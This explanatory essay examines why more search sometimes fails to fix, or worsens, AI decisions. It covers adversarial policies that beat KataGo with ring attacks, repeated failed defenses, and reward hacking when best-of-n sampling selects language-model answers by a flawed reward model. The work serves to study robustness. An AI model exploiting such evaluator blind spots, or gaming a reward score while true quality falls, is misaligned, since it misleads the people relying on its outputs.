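### Replaying the decisive positions

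The adversary's falling win rate suggests that search helps, but Wang and colleagues point out three other things that could lower it. The adversary assumes that the victim does not search, and this becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. The adversary also never met victims with such large budgets in training, so it is playing against an unfamiliar opponent. And a victim that searches more may simply build fewer rings, without being any better at judging them. (They compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one.)

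The adversary's own mistakes affected the results. In one set of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, it lost nine. In five of those losses, the victim had already fallen for the attack and the adversary had a certain win but let the victim escape. When Wang and colleagues replayed these five positions with a more accurate simulation of the victim, the adversary found the winning move in all of them.

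A budget sweep on fixed positions avoids most of these problems, because the adversary no longer has any moves to make. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each where it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more visits in those positions:

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
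| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the fight without settling it. In one game KataGo found the winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to the winning move at 250,000, so even here testing a single budget is not enough. Ten hand-picked positions are a small sample, but the improvement is large, and 500,000 visits is practical for a serious analysis.

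These ten games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final version had trained against victims with up to 131,072. Wang and colleagues took 25 of the early version's wins against a victim with 1,600 visits and 25 of the final version's wins against one with ten million. In each game, they counted the moves between the victim's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. The average was 6.4 moves for the early version and 8.4 for the final one, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 2 percent of the time. Some of the difference may come from selection, since a victim with ten million visits would have escaped shallower traps, and the sample includes only games the victim lost. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the final version still won about three quarters of its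 games at ten million visits.

A search can need far more visits to read two moves deeper. If it gives a tenth of its visits at each step to the move that continues the capture, it needs about 1,000 visits to reach the end of a three-move line once, and about 100 million for an eight-move line. In practice it needs more, because reaching the end once rarely changes the decision. Six of the early version's traps were only three moves deep. KataGo escaped two of them at 50,000 visits and five at 500,000, and it needed between 1 and 2.5 million to escape the sixth.

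Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary while using a million visits per move. They gave KataGo a billion visits in each position, roughly a hundred times what programs use in computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### Changing the position or the network instead

The sweep shows that fixing this failure with more search takes a lot of compute, but not why the failure happens. To find the cause, an investigator can keep the search budget fixed and change something else.

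One such test is to edit the position. Wang and colleagues took boards with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Without any search, many KataGo networks scored the two versions very differently, and the difference also appeared in particular channels inside the network. Wu described the same result in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong forum post. In many positions from the attack, the misjudgement goes away when the ring is broken, even if the group inside it remains surrounded. Wu's explanation is that information passes around the ring from stone to stone, and the network does not detect when it has returned to a point already counted, so it counts the ring's *liberties* (the empty points next to it, which keep it from capture) several times and scores a doomed group as very safe.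 That mechanism is a hypothesis, but the edited boards are good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement.

Another test is to replace the network. In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Five months later, Wang and colleagues ran the original adversary against the retrained network. Together with the earlier results, this gives four combinations, here with the adversary's win rate in each:

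| Network | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 100% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023, retrained | 5.9% | 0% (1,600 visits) |

Adding search first lowers the adversary's win rate by 28 points, and retraining then lowers it by the other 72. In the reverse order, retraining lowers it by 94 points and search by 6. In the chess endgames, whichever repair came first accounted for nearly all the improvement. Here retraining accounts for most of it in either order, and the retrained network without search did far better than the old one with ten million visits. The retrained network is also larger (60 blocks of layers instead of 40), but size does not explain the result, since a 60-block network from just before the retraining lost all 50 of its games at 200 visits.

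However, all four numbers come from one fixed adversary. When Wang and colleagues trained it further against the retrained networks, its win rate rose to 47 percent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000, though the last figure comes from only 40 games. The adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

### Three attempts at a lasting repair

An adaptive attacker is a much harder test. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of defense and trained new adversaries against each.

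The first defense was KataGo's own retraining, which kept adding ring positions as players found them. After Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 network, Wu also added positions from the new attacks. By May 2024 this had cut one adversary's win rate from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, longer ring and won 75 percent of its games.

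The second repair consisted of nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, the victim played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. The victims quickly learned to beat the adversaries they had met. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The adversary from the last round still beat the final victim.

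The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo's networks were *convolutional*, meaning each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that this might lead them to learn a local rule that fails on large rings. A *transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it could beat professionals, winning two games out of three. It was also vulnerable to the rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against this one at 512 visits.

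| Victim | Fresh adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes the two designs on ring positions from 24 of the original attack games. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

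Some of the new attacks became much weaker when the victim searched more. Two other adversaries won 81 and 91 percent of their games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. Someone who had found only these two attacks would have concluded that eight times more search made this victim nearly safe, but the adversary in the table won 42 percent of its games against the same network at 65,536 visits. A budget sweep tests one failure at a time, so it can't show that a system is safe.

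One adversary that did not use rings got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, which later brought a dead group back to life. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply above about 1,000. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference from the ring attacks to how far ahead the victim has to look. Here that distance is short and fixed, so a modest search finds the problem. With a ring, the attacker can make the decisive move almost any number of moves before the capture.

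### Why self-play is the main suspect

Rings are rare in normal Go, and a program that trains against itself never faces an opponent that builds them on purpose. So its network can learn a wrong rule for judging groups and rarely lose a game because of it. Ring attacks have also beaten Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which share KataGo's basic training method, and FineArt and Golaxy, closed systems that probably share it too. After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play training as a likely remaining cause. The transformer became vulnerable early in training, and further training made it both stronger and more vulnerable.

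This is an argument by elimination, and it leaves other possibilities open. All of these programs use deep networks, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness may be common to deep learning in general, or that a much deeper transformer might not have it. A strong Go network trained without self-play games would be a useful comparison. A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained networks had seen many rings and still misjudged new ones. They seem to have learned the particular rings they were shown, whereas a person who knows how to beat one ring attack can almost certainly beat the others.

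KataGo has become stronger since these tests. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo's training site added two very strong networks in March and April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks. The training site rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness that they all share. The higher ratings are therefore not evidence that the newer networks judge rings correctly.

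### Would enough search have fixed it?

Some evidence points to the search instead. Wang and colleagues accept that a program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, and 500,000 visits fixed eight of the ten positions. Tseng and colleagues built a small example on an 11-by-11 board in which the transformer gave the losing side a 79.9 percent chance of winning at 512 visits, but only 6.5 percent at 2,048. An engineer with only that example would have good reason to raise the search budget.

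In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, a reader suggested that the attacks exploit a horizon. In this explanation, the loss lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and the search then gives the lines leading to it too few visits to find it. The ring would be incidental, and KataGo would be failing in the way Shannon described, where a program ends its search just before the opponent recaptures a queen. Wu replied that even the variants that looked different were attacks on rings.

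The edited boards support Wu's explanation. In the 11-by-11 example, changing one stone to break the ring cut the losing side's estimated chance of winning from 79.9 to 1.7 percent, with the budget still at 512 visits. If depth were the only problem, breaking the ring should have made little difference. The network's misjudgement makes the attack possible, but the reader was right that depth matters too, because the depth of the trap determines how much search it takes to overcome the misjudgement.

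Unlimited search would fix every failure, but only because a search that runs to the end of every game never calls the evaluator. This holds for any board game and any evaluator, so it can't help to locate the fault. An engineer can instead compare what each repair requires and which attacks it stops. A larger search budget works against shallow traps, but the attacker can set deeper ones, and a billion visits were not enough for the five hardest positions. Retraining took few resources and worked well against attacks that the developers already knew about. Neither repair has been enough against new attacks.

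The evidence therefore suggests that the fault is in the network, but it doesn't show which output is responsible. The evaluator may score the ring as safe even when the search reaches positions close to the capture. The prior may also give the saving move so little probability that the search rarely explores it. An evaluator that scores the ring as safe would make this worse, because the saving move would then appear to waste a turn. The number of visits the saving move received in those five positions would help distinguish between these two explanations.

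## When more search makes decisions worse

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it can also make decisions worse. Exact search led to worse decisions in translation, and larger search budgets eventually did the same for KataGo on hard Go endgames.

More search can make decisions worse in three ways. A search may look so far ahead that its samples no longer cover the good options. It may examine more candidates and so find more that the evaluator overrates. Or it may combine many slightly wrong scores into a result that is less reliable than a single score. Each cause produces different symptoms, and fixing one may not fix the others.

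### Looking too far ahead with a perfect evaluator

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the evaluator has no errors. A program moves through a chain of states and has A actions in each. One action takes it a step along the chain, and the others lead to a dead end it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A perfect evaluator gives every state on the chain a positive value and the dead end a value of zero.

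The search draws m random sequences of n actions, follows each to its last state and picks the sequence with the best final score. Only one of the A^n possible sequences stays on the chain, so each draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/A^n. The chance that at least one of the m draws finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/A^n)^m

With ten actions and 1,000 samples, this chance falls very quickly:

| Length of sequence | Possible sequences | Chance of finding the good one |
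|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.99996 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0000001 |

When the search misses, every sequence it has drawn scores zero and its choice is a guess. A search that looked only one step ahead would try the ten actions, find one with a positive value and choose correctly every time. Looking ten steps ahead takes ten times as much simulation for the same number of samples but makes the decision worse, and the error comes entirely from the search.

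The example overstates the difficulty, because real planners rarely draw actions uniformly at random. If a learned policy proposes the right action nine times out of ten, a single ten-step sample stays on the chain 35 percent of the time, and 1,000 samples will almost certainly include a good one. The problem returns when the policy gives a necessary action a very low probability. Chang and colleagues think this problem helps explain why planners of this type often look only about three steps ahead. The other reason is that a learned dynamics model's errors accumulate over longer sequences.

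An investigator can recognize this failure because replacing the evaluator with an oracle will not improve the system's decisions, but drawing more samples of the same length or shortening the sequences will.

### The highest of many scores is usually too high

Even if an evaluator's errors are unbiased, so that its scores are too high as often as too low, the candidate with the highest score will tend to be one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where managers rank projects by estimated value and are disappointed, on average, by the one they pick.

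If N options all have a true value of 0 and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, then all N scores lie below x with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that one score lies below x. A single score exceeds 2 only 2.3 percent of the time, but the highest of 100 scores exceeds 2 about 90 percent of the time. The expected highest score is 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. All of this is error, since every option is worth 0. The error grows without limit as N increases, but slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N.

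Differences in true value reduce the excess. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's score is 0.54 too high on average, and the choice is correct 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. (They come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after finding an error in their simulation. The original article had put the excess at only 0.22 and 0.05.)

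A candidate with an inflated score can still be a good choice. Let each candidate's true value V and the evaluator's error X both be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the score be S = V + X. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so a candidate's expected true value is half its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of N scores is √2 times the figures above.

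| Candidates | Score of the chosen one | Its true value | True value if scores were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score overstates the true value by a growing amount, from 1.09 to 2.29, but the true value also rises. More search still helps here, although the evaluator's errors reduce the benefit.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward the average in proportion to how noisy it is. Here that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice, because the ranking stays the same. The adjustment can improve the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, since it then shrinks the noisier ones more.

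### When the chosen option itself gets worse

A larger search lowers the true value of the chosen option only if very high scores come mostly from error. Suppose 999 in 1,000 candidates receive a score equal to their true value, which is normally distributed as before. The remaining one has a true value of 0, the average, but the evaluator scores it above everything else.

With 10 candidates, the search almost never finds such an answer, and the chosen option is worth 1.52 on average. With 100 candidates, the average rises to 2.27. With 1,000, the candidates include at least one bad answer 63 percent of the time, and the average falls to 1.19. With 10,000, the average is close to 0, no better than picking a candidate at random. The evaluator was wrong about one candidate in 1,000 at every search size, and a test on a few hundred random candidates would probably have missed the error.

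*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how raising the score threshold for accepting candidates affects their expected true value when value and error are independent. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential, as normal errors do, raising the threshold raises the expected true value without limit, provided that value has no upper limit. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. If errors are heavy-tailed and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average for all candidates, because a very high score nearly always comes from one enormous error on a candidate of ordinary quality.

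Independent errors cannot make the selected candidates worse than average, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. Selection does that only when the errors depend on quality, for example when an evaluator favors long answers and long answers are more often wrong. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in *reward models*, which are verifiers that learn from human preferences. The scores one model gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. They also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. If quality falls when candidates are selected with such a model, a link between error and quality is therefore a more likely explanation than heavy tails.

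To recognize this failure, an investigator needs to plot both the score of the chosen option and its true value against the number of candidates. The score always rises. A widening gap between the curves is only the optimizer's curse, and the search is still helping as long as the true value keeps rising.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest search over a language model's answers is *best-of-n*. The model writes n answers, a verifier scores them all, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. This search is exact over the n answers, so it makes no search errors among them. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied when best-of-n's results get worse as n grows. They call it *reward hacking* when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

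Their analysis replaces each score with its percentile u among all the answers the model might write. The answer that best-of-n returns then has a percentile with probability density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the result is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. Khalaf and colleagues derive four patterns from the slope of r at its two ends:

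| Among the lowest-scoring answers, quality | Among the highest-scoring answers, quality | As n grows, the result |
|---|---|---|
| rises with score | rises with score | keeps improving |
| rises with score | falls with score | improves, then declines |
| falls with score | rises with score | declines, then improves |
| falls with score | falls with score | keeps declining |

They state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The expected quality is then 0.41 for 1 sample, 0.63 for 3, 0.30 for 20 and 0.95 for 300, so the curve turns twice. The claim does hold when r(u) turns at most once, as it does for an evaluator whose scores track quality until near the top and mislead above that. An engineer who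 cannot assume this should continue a sweep past the first peak.

Their remedy, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers whose scores and true quality are both known to find the n at which expected quality stops rising. It can also tune a softer rule that picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). Every answer is equally likely when λ is zero, and the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

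In one test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the scores misleading for only the top 5 percent. From about 50 samples upward, the tuned soft rule gave results about 10 percent better than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by an established one, which stood in for true quality. When quality rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak. When higher scores went with lower quality throughout, the best setting ignored the scores. The method needs true values only once, for calibration, but someone has to supply them for answers like those the system will handle.

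### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A different remedy lowers the scores of answers that the evaluator is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and chose the answer with the highest adjusted score. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering uncertain estimates.

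They tested the method with a language model of three billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. The small network learned only from answers to training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two sets contain harder mathematics and mixed reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
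|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5% | 11.5 → 8.5% | 17.3 → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 22.9 → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1% | 12.3 → 10.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's choices became almost entirely wrong as the number of answers grew. The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. However, on the two sets that the small network had not trained on, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose score was still harmful even with the penalty applied.

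Part of the effect may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Answers in the usual format look familiar to the small network, so the penalty may partly work as a format check. It would presumably also penalize correct answers reached by an unusual route. When a verifier guides a search through partial answers, the search can select overrated candidates in the same way at every step.

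### How looking ahead can add errors

Unlike best-of-n, a tree search backs up scores from its leaves, and this can make errors worse. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found that deeper minimax search led to worse decisions in a family of artificial board-splitting games. This effect, where more search leads to worse moves with nothing else changed, is called *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this work and extends it.

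A small calculation shows how backing up scores can increase their errors. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the program, the evaluator has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong about each one, and a player who can win has exactly one winning move. The calculation starts from a lost position with two moves, each of which allows the opponent two replies.

1. After either move, one reply wins for the opponent and the other throws the win away.
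2. The move looks winning to the program only if the evaluator misscores the strong reply and correctly scores the weak one. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
3. Minimax calls the original position won if at least one of the two moves looks winning. The probability is 1 − 0.91² = 0.17.

Scoring the original position directly would have been wrong 10 percent of the time. Looking two moves ahead raises the error rate to 33 percent when each position has ten available moves. In won positions, the error rate after looking two moves ahead is 17 percent when each position has two available moves and 46 percent when each has ten.

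In a forgiving game, the same calculation shows that search reduces errors. If both of the opponent's replies win for the opponent, the program rates a move as good only when the evaluator misscores both, which happens 1 percent of the time. The error rate for the original position then falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Most real games are more like this, because a good position usually has several good continuations.

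Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010. As Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize it, pathology is strongest when the game offers many moves in each position, neighboring positions have little similarity in value, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. In the calculation above, more moves create more chances for a decisive evaluation error, and low similarity lets a single error change the result. Coarse scores produce many ties, which leave the search no basis for choosing the better move. Nau and colleagues found that pathology was not widespread in real games, though it did occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

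### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

The averaging in Monte Carlo tree search causes a separate problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games in which they could set the *critical rate*, which is the probability that each of the other moves loses when a player has a winning move. At a rate of 1, a player with a winning move has only one, as in the unforgiving game.

In such a game with two moves per position and a perfect evaluator, all positions immediately after the right move are won and all those after the wrong move are lost, so the share of won positions differs by 1. One level deeper it differs by a half, then by a quarter, and ten levels deeper by about one in a thousand. If the search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to deep positions and the averages for the two moves become nearly equal. Minimax with the same perfect scores would choose correctly at any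 depth, so the fault lies in averaging over moves that no competent player would make.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens in games with a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant c is large enough. With 100 visits, their proof requires c to be at least about 330, while typical values are near 1. In experiments, however, they often saw pathology at much lower values of c. They generated 500 games for each setting, gave the search between 10 and 100,000 visits, and drew its scores from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost chess positions.

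At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made decisions worse at every exploration constant and number of moves per position tested. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and strong exploration, and at 0.5 the effect almost vanished. These results differ from the earlier finding about coarse scores, because Stockfish's scores are finely graded. Deeper search also made minimax's decisions worse in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

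Chess seems to contain both forgiving and unforgiving positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates with deep Stockfish searches and found values above 0.9 in roughly 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. Later in the game, most rates were either below 0.1 or above 0.9. But a real game mixes forgiving and unforgiving positions along one line of play, whereas their artificial games kept the same rate throughout. Their search also had no policy prior to steer visits away from bad moves. They leave open whether more search makes decisions worse in real applications, and recommend testing a range of search budgets before using such a system.

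Overestimation by selection can also produce a falling curve, so the curve alone does not identify the cause. To test the combining rule, an investigator can keep the tree and its leaf scores fixed and change only how the search combines the scores, for example from an average to minimax. If the decisions improve, the combining rule contributed to the failure. The investigator can also replace the leaf scores with true values. This removes all of minimax's errors, but Monte Carlo tree search may still fail if it explores too evenly.

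### The same planner in two agents

In the cases so far, the evaluator stayed the same while the search changed, but when an agent learns from its own actions, changing the search also changes the evaluator. Chang and colleagues studied this with two agents that learn to control simulated robots by trial and error. TD-MPC2 plans its actions by searching with a learned dynamics model. MR.Q has a similar model but uses it only during training, to help its networks represent the robot's situation, and takes its actions directly from a policy network.

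The planner works like this:

1. It draws 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random.
2. For each sequence, it uses the dynamics model to predict the states and rewards, and adds the value network's estimate for the last state.
3. It keeps the 64 best sequences, draws new random ones around them and repeats, for six rounds in total.
4. It chooses one of the best sequences, carries out only the first action and then plans again.

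Chang and colleagues added this planner to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and trained both versions of each agent on 17 tasks. The planner improved TD-MPC2 on 12 tasks and MR.Q on only one. Differences in the models' accuracy did not explain this difference. In the table, "error" is the average gap between the value the planner predicts and the true value, and "change" is the planner's effect on a scale where a perfect score is 1,000.

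| Task | MR.Q: error | MR.Q: change | TD-MPC2: error | TD-MPC2: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 12.5 | −263 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Humanoid, stand | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Dog, stand | 15.5 | −238 | 3.7 | −349 |

On the walking robot, the two agents had nearly the same prediction error, but the planner helped one and harmed the other. On the humanoid, the planner badly harmed the agent with the more accurate predictions. These errors are averages over the situations each trained agent reaches. A planner searches for the highest predicted value, so a few large overestimates can matter more than the average error.

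Chang and colleagues propose *distribution shift* as the cause. The value network learns from actions that the agent has taken, and with a planner those are the planner's actions. But each training target has the form

reward + γ · Q(next state, the policy network's action)

where Q is the value network's own estimate and γ discounts later rewards. The target therefore uses the value of an action that the policy network would take, while the data show what happens after the planner's actions. If the two differ, the network has to estimate values for actions it has rarely seen tried. The policy network learns to prefer actions with high estimates, so it favors the overestimates, and these enter the next round of targets. Using the planner's action in the targets would remove the mismatch, but the agent would have to run a search for each of the 256 examples in every training step.

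The measurements fit this account. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced overestimation on nearly every task, and the one task where the planner helped had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were well above the true values on the five tasks where planning hurt performance. This is a correlation, and poor performance could itself make a value estimate look too high. A stronger test is to reduce the overestimation and see whether the planner starts to help.

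### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues built a version of MR.Q, called MRS.Q, with the planner and ten value networks. Whenever the agent estimates the value of an action chosen by the policy network, it uses the lowest of the ten networks' estimates. This reverses the optimizer's curse, because the lowest of ten unbiased estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, as far below the true value as the highest is above it. The networks mostly agree about familiar actions, so this penalty is large only for unfamiliar ones, where they disagree.

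They compared the agents on more than 50 tasks from three benchmarks, one of which comes in versions with and without robot hands:

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

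With the ten networks, the planner slightly improved MR.Q's score on Gym instead of halving it, and nearly doubled the score on the tasks with hands. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, so Chang and colleagues reversed the changes one at a time. Going back to two value networks lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the tasks with hands. Keeping the lowest estimate in training but letting the planner use the average lowered it by 0.33 and 0.19. Overestimation therefore does damage both in training and in planning.

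This explanation doesn't account for all the results. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q remained slightly behind MR.Q without a planner, although in a timing test it took 53 hours to train, compared with 10 for MR.Q. The basic planner also helped MR.Q a little on the tasks with hands, without any pessimism. When Chang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 the lowest of ten estimates, its Gym score rose by only 0.07, which could be chance, so something other than the missing pessimism must explain most of its trouble there.

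Even so, the failure in this experiment comes from combining the planner and the value network. MR.Q's value network supports a strong policy without a planner, and the same planner improves TD-MPC2 on most tasks, so both parts would pass separate tests. An investigator examining one bad decision by the combined agent could correctly report an evaluator error, because the value network overrated the chosen action. But the network learned that error from data the planner had collected. Retraining it the same way would probably reproduce the error, while removing the planner and retraining would restore MR.Q's performance without changing the network's design.

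## Tracing a misjudged position in a chess engine

In the robot experiments, the planner changed the value network by changing its training data. Stockfish's network stays fixed during play, but the engine's search and evaluator still depend on each other because the search uses the network's scores to decide which moves to skip. If the network scores a position too highly, the search may skip the moves that would expose the mistake.

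### How NNUE scores a position so quickly

Stockfish's evaluator is an *NNUE*, an efficiently updatable neural network. Its design relies on each move changing very little on the chessboard.

In the original design, the network has one input for each combination of a side's king square, a non-king piece's type and color, and that piece's square. This encoding, described in Näf's *NNUE*, gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs per side. An input is 1 if its combination is on the board and 0 if not, so at most 30 of a side's inputs are 1 at any time.

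The first layer turns these inputs into 256 numbers for each side. An ordinary network layer of this size would need more than ten million multiplications per side. NNUE avoids them as follows:

1. Because every input is 0 or 1, the engine only has to add up the weights of the inputs that are 1. The chess programmer H. G. Muller points this out in the forum thread *256 in NNUE?*.
2. When a knight moves, one input changes to 0 and another to 1. The engine subtracts 256 weights from each side's stored sums and adds 256 others.
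3. When a king moves, all the inputs for its side change, so the engine recomputes that side's sums from scratch.

The engine has to compute the remaining layers in full for every position, so they are small. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that these layers reduce the 512 numbers from both sides to 32, then to another 32, and finally to a single score. This takes about 17,000 multiplications, which the engine does with 8-bit integers because a processor can multiply dozens of these in one instruction. A contributor to the forum thread *Basic NNUE questions* put the resulting rounding error at about a tenth of a pawn for ordinary scores. According to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, a graphics processor would not help because starting each computation there takes too long for such a small network.

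Later networks have different inputs but keep this structure. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions per second. A slower network means fewer positions searched, so its scores must be accurate enough to make up for them. The developers accepted a slightly slower network in August 2026 because its better scores won out at very long time limits, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records. (Next Chess Move is a site that tests each development version of Stockfish and reprints the developers' notes.)

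### How a score decides what the search skips

Stockfish reaches great depth by skipping most moves. An unsigned guide for contributors, *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, estimates that the search effectively follows 1.35 to 1.7 moves per position, out of about 36 legal ones. It calls the shortcuts used to skip the rest "unsound tricks", and many of them rely on the network's score.

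One such method is *futility pruning*. At each position, the search compares the *static score* (the evaluator's score without any lookahead) with beta, the value to which the opponent can already hold the program elsewhere. If the static score exceeds beta by a wide enough margin, the search abandons the branch without trying any moves, on the assumption that no continuation would bring the score back down. In a 2025 version of Stockfish's search code, the basic margin is 110 points for each remaining half-move of search, minus 37. A pawn is worth about 200 of these points. With six half-moves left, the margin is 6 × 110 − 37 = 623.

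Suppose a position is really a draw, worth 0, and beta is 100. The opponent should steer toward this position, because 0 is better for the opponent than 100. Whether the search can discover this depends on the static score:

| Static score | Score minus margin | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 177, above beta | abandons the branch and returns 333 |
| 650 | 27, below beta | looks at the moves |

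At 800, the evaluator error can cause a search error, because the search will miss any forced draw inside the pruned branch. An investigator who found the drawing line missing from the log might well blame the search, even though the code ran as intended. The contributors' guide estimates that futility pruning is correct 94 to 95 percent of the time.

*Null-move pruning* also depends on the score. When the score is well above beta, the engine passes its turn and runs a shallower search. If the result is still above beta, it abandons the branch. The higher the score, the shallower this search is. With twelve half-moves left to search, it goes three half-moves deep when the score is 200 points above beta, but at 700 points above beta its depth is zero and it looks at little more than captures.

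The score also affects how much the engine reduces the search depth for unpromising moves. The engine reduces it more when the static score for the side to move has not risen since that side's previous turn.

The search now relies more on the network than it used to. According to the guide, the developers raised the depth limit for futility pruning from 8 to 9 and then to 11 as the network improved. The limit is 13 in the 2025 code. So although the network is wrong less often, its errors have more influence on the search.

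### Positions that look won but are not

A *fortress* is a position in which one side is far ahead in material but cannot make progress. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai, Black offered a queen for a knight, and White took it. The pawns then locked together and kept White's extra queen out, so the game was drawn.

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) reports that every leading engine of the time also took the queen. After the pawns had locked, the engine Rybka put White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and following a slower plan, so the capture turns a win into a draw. These engines had hand-written evaluators, so the problem did not begin with neural networks.

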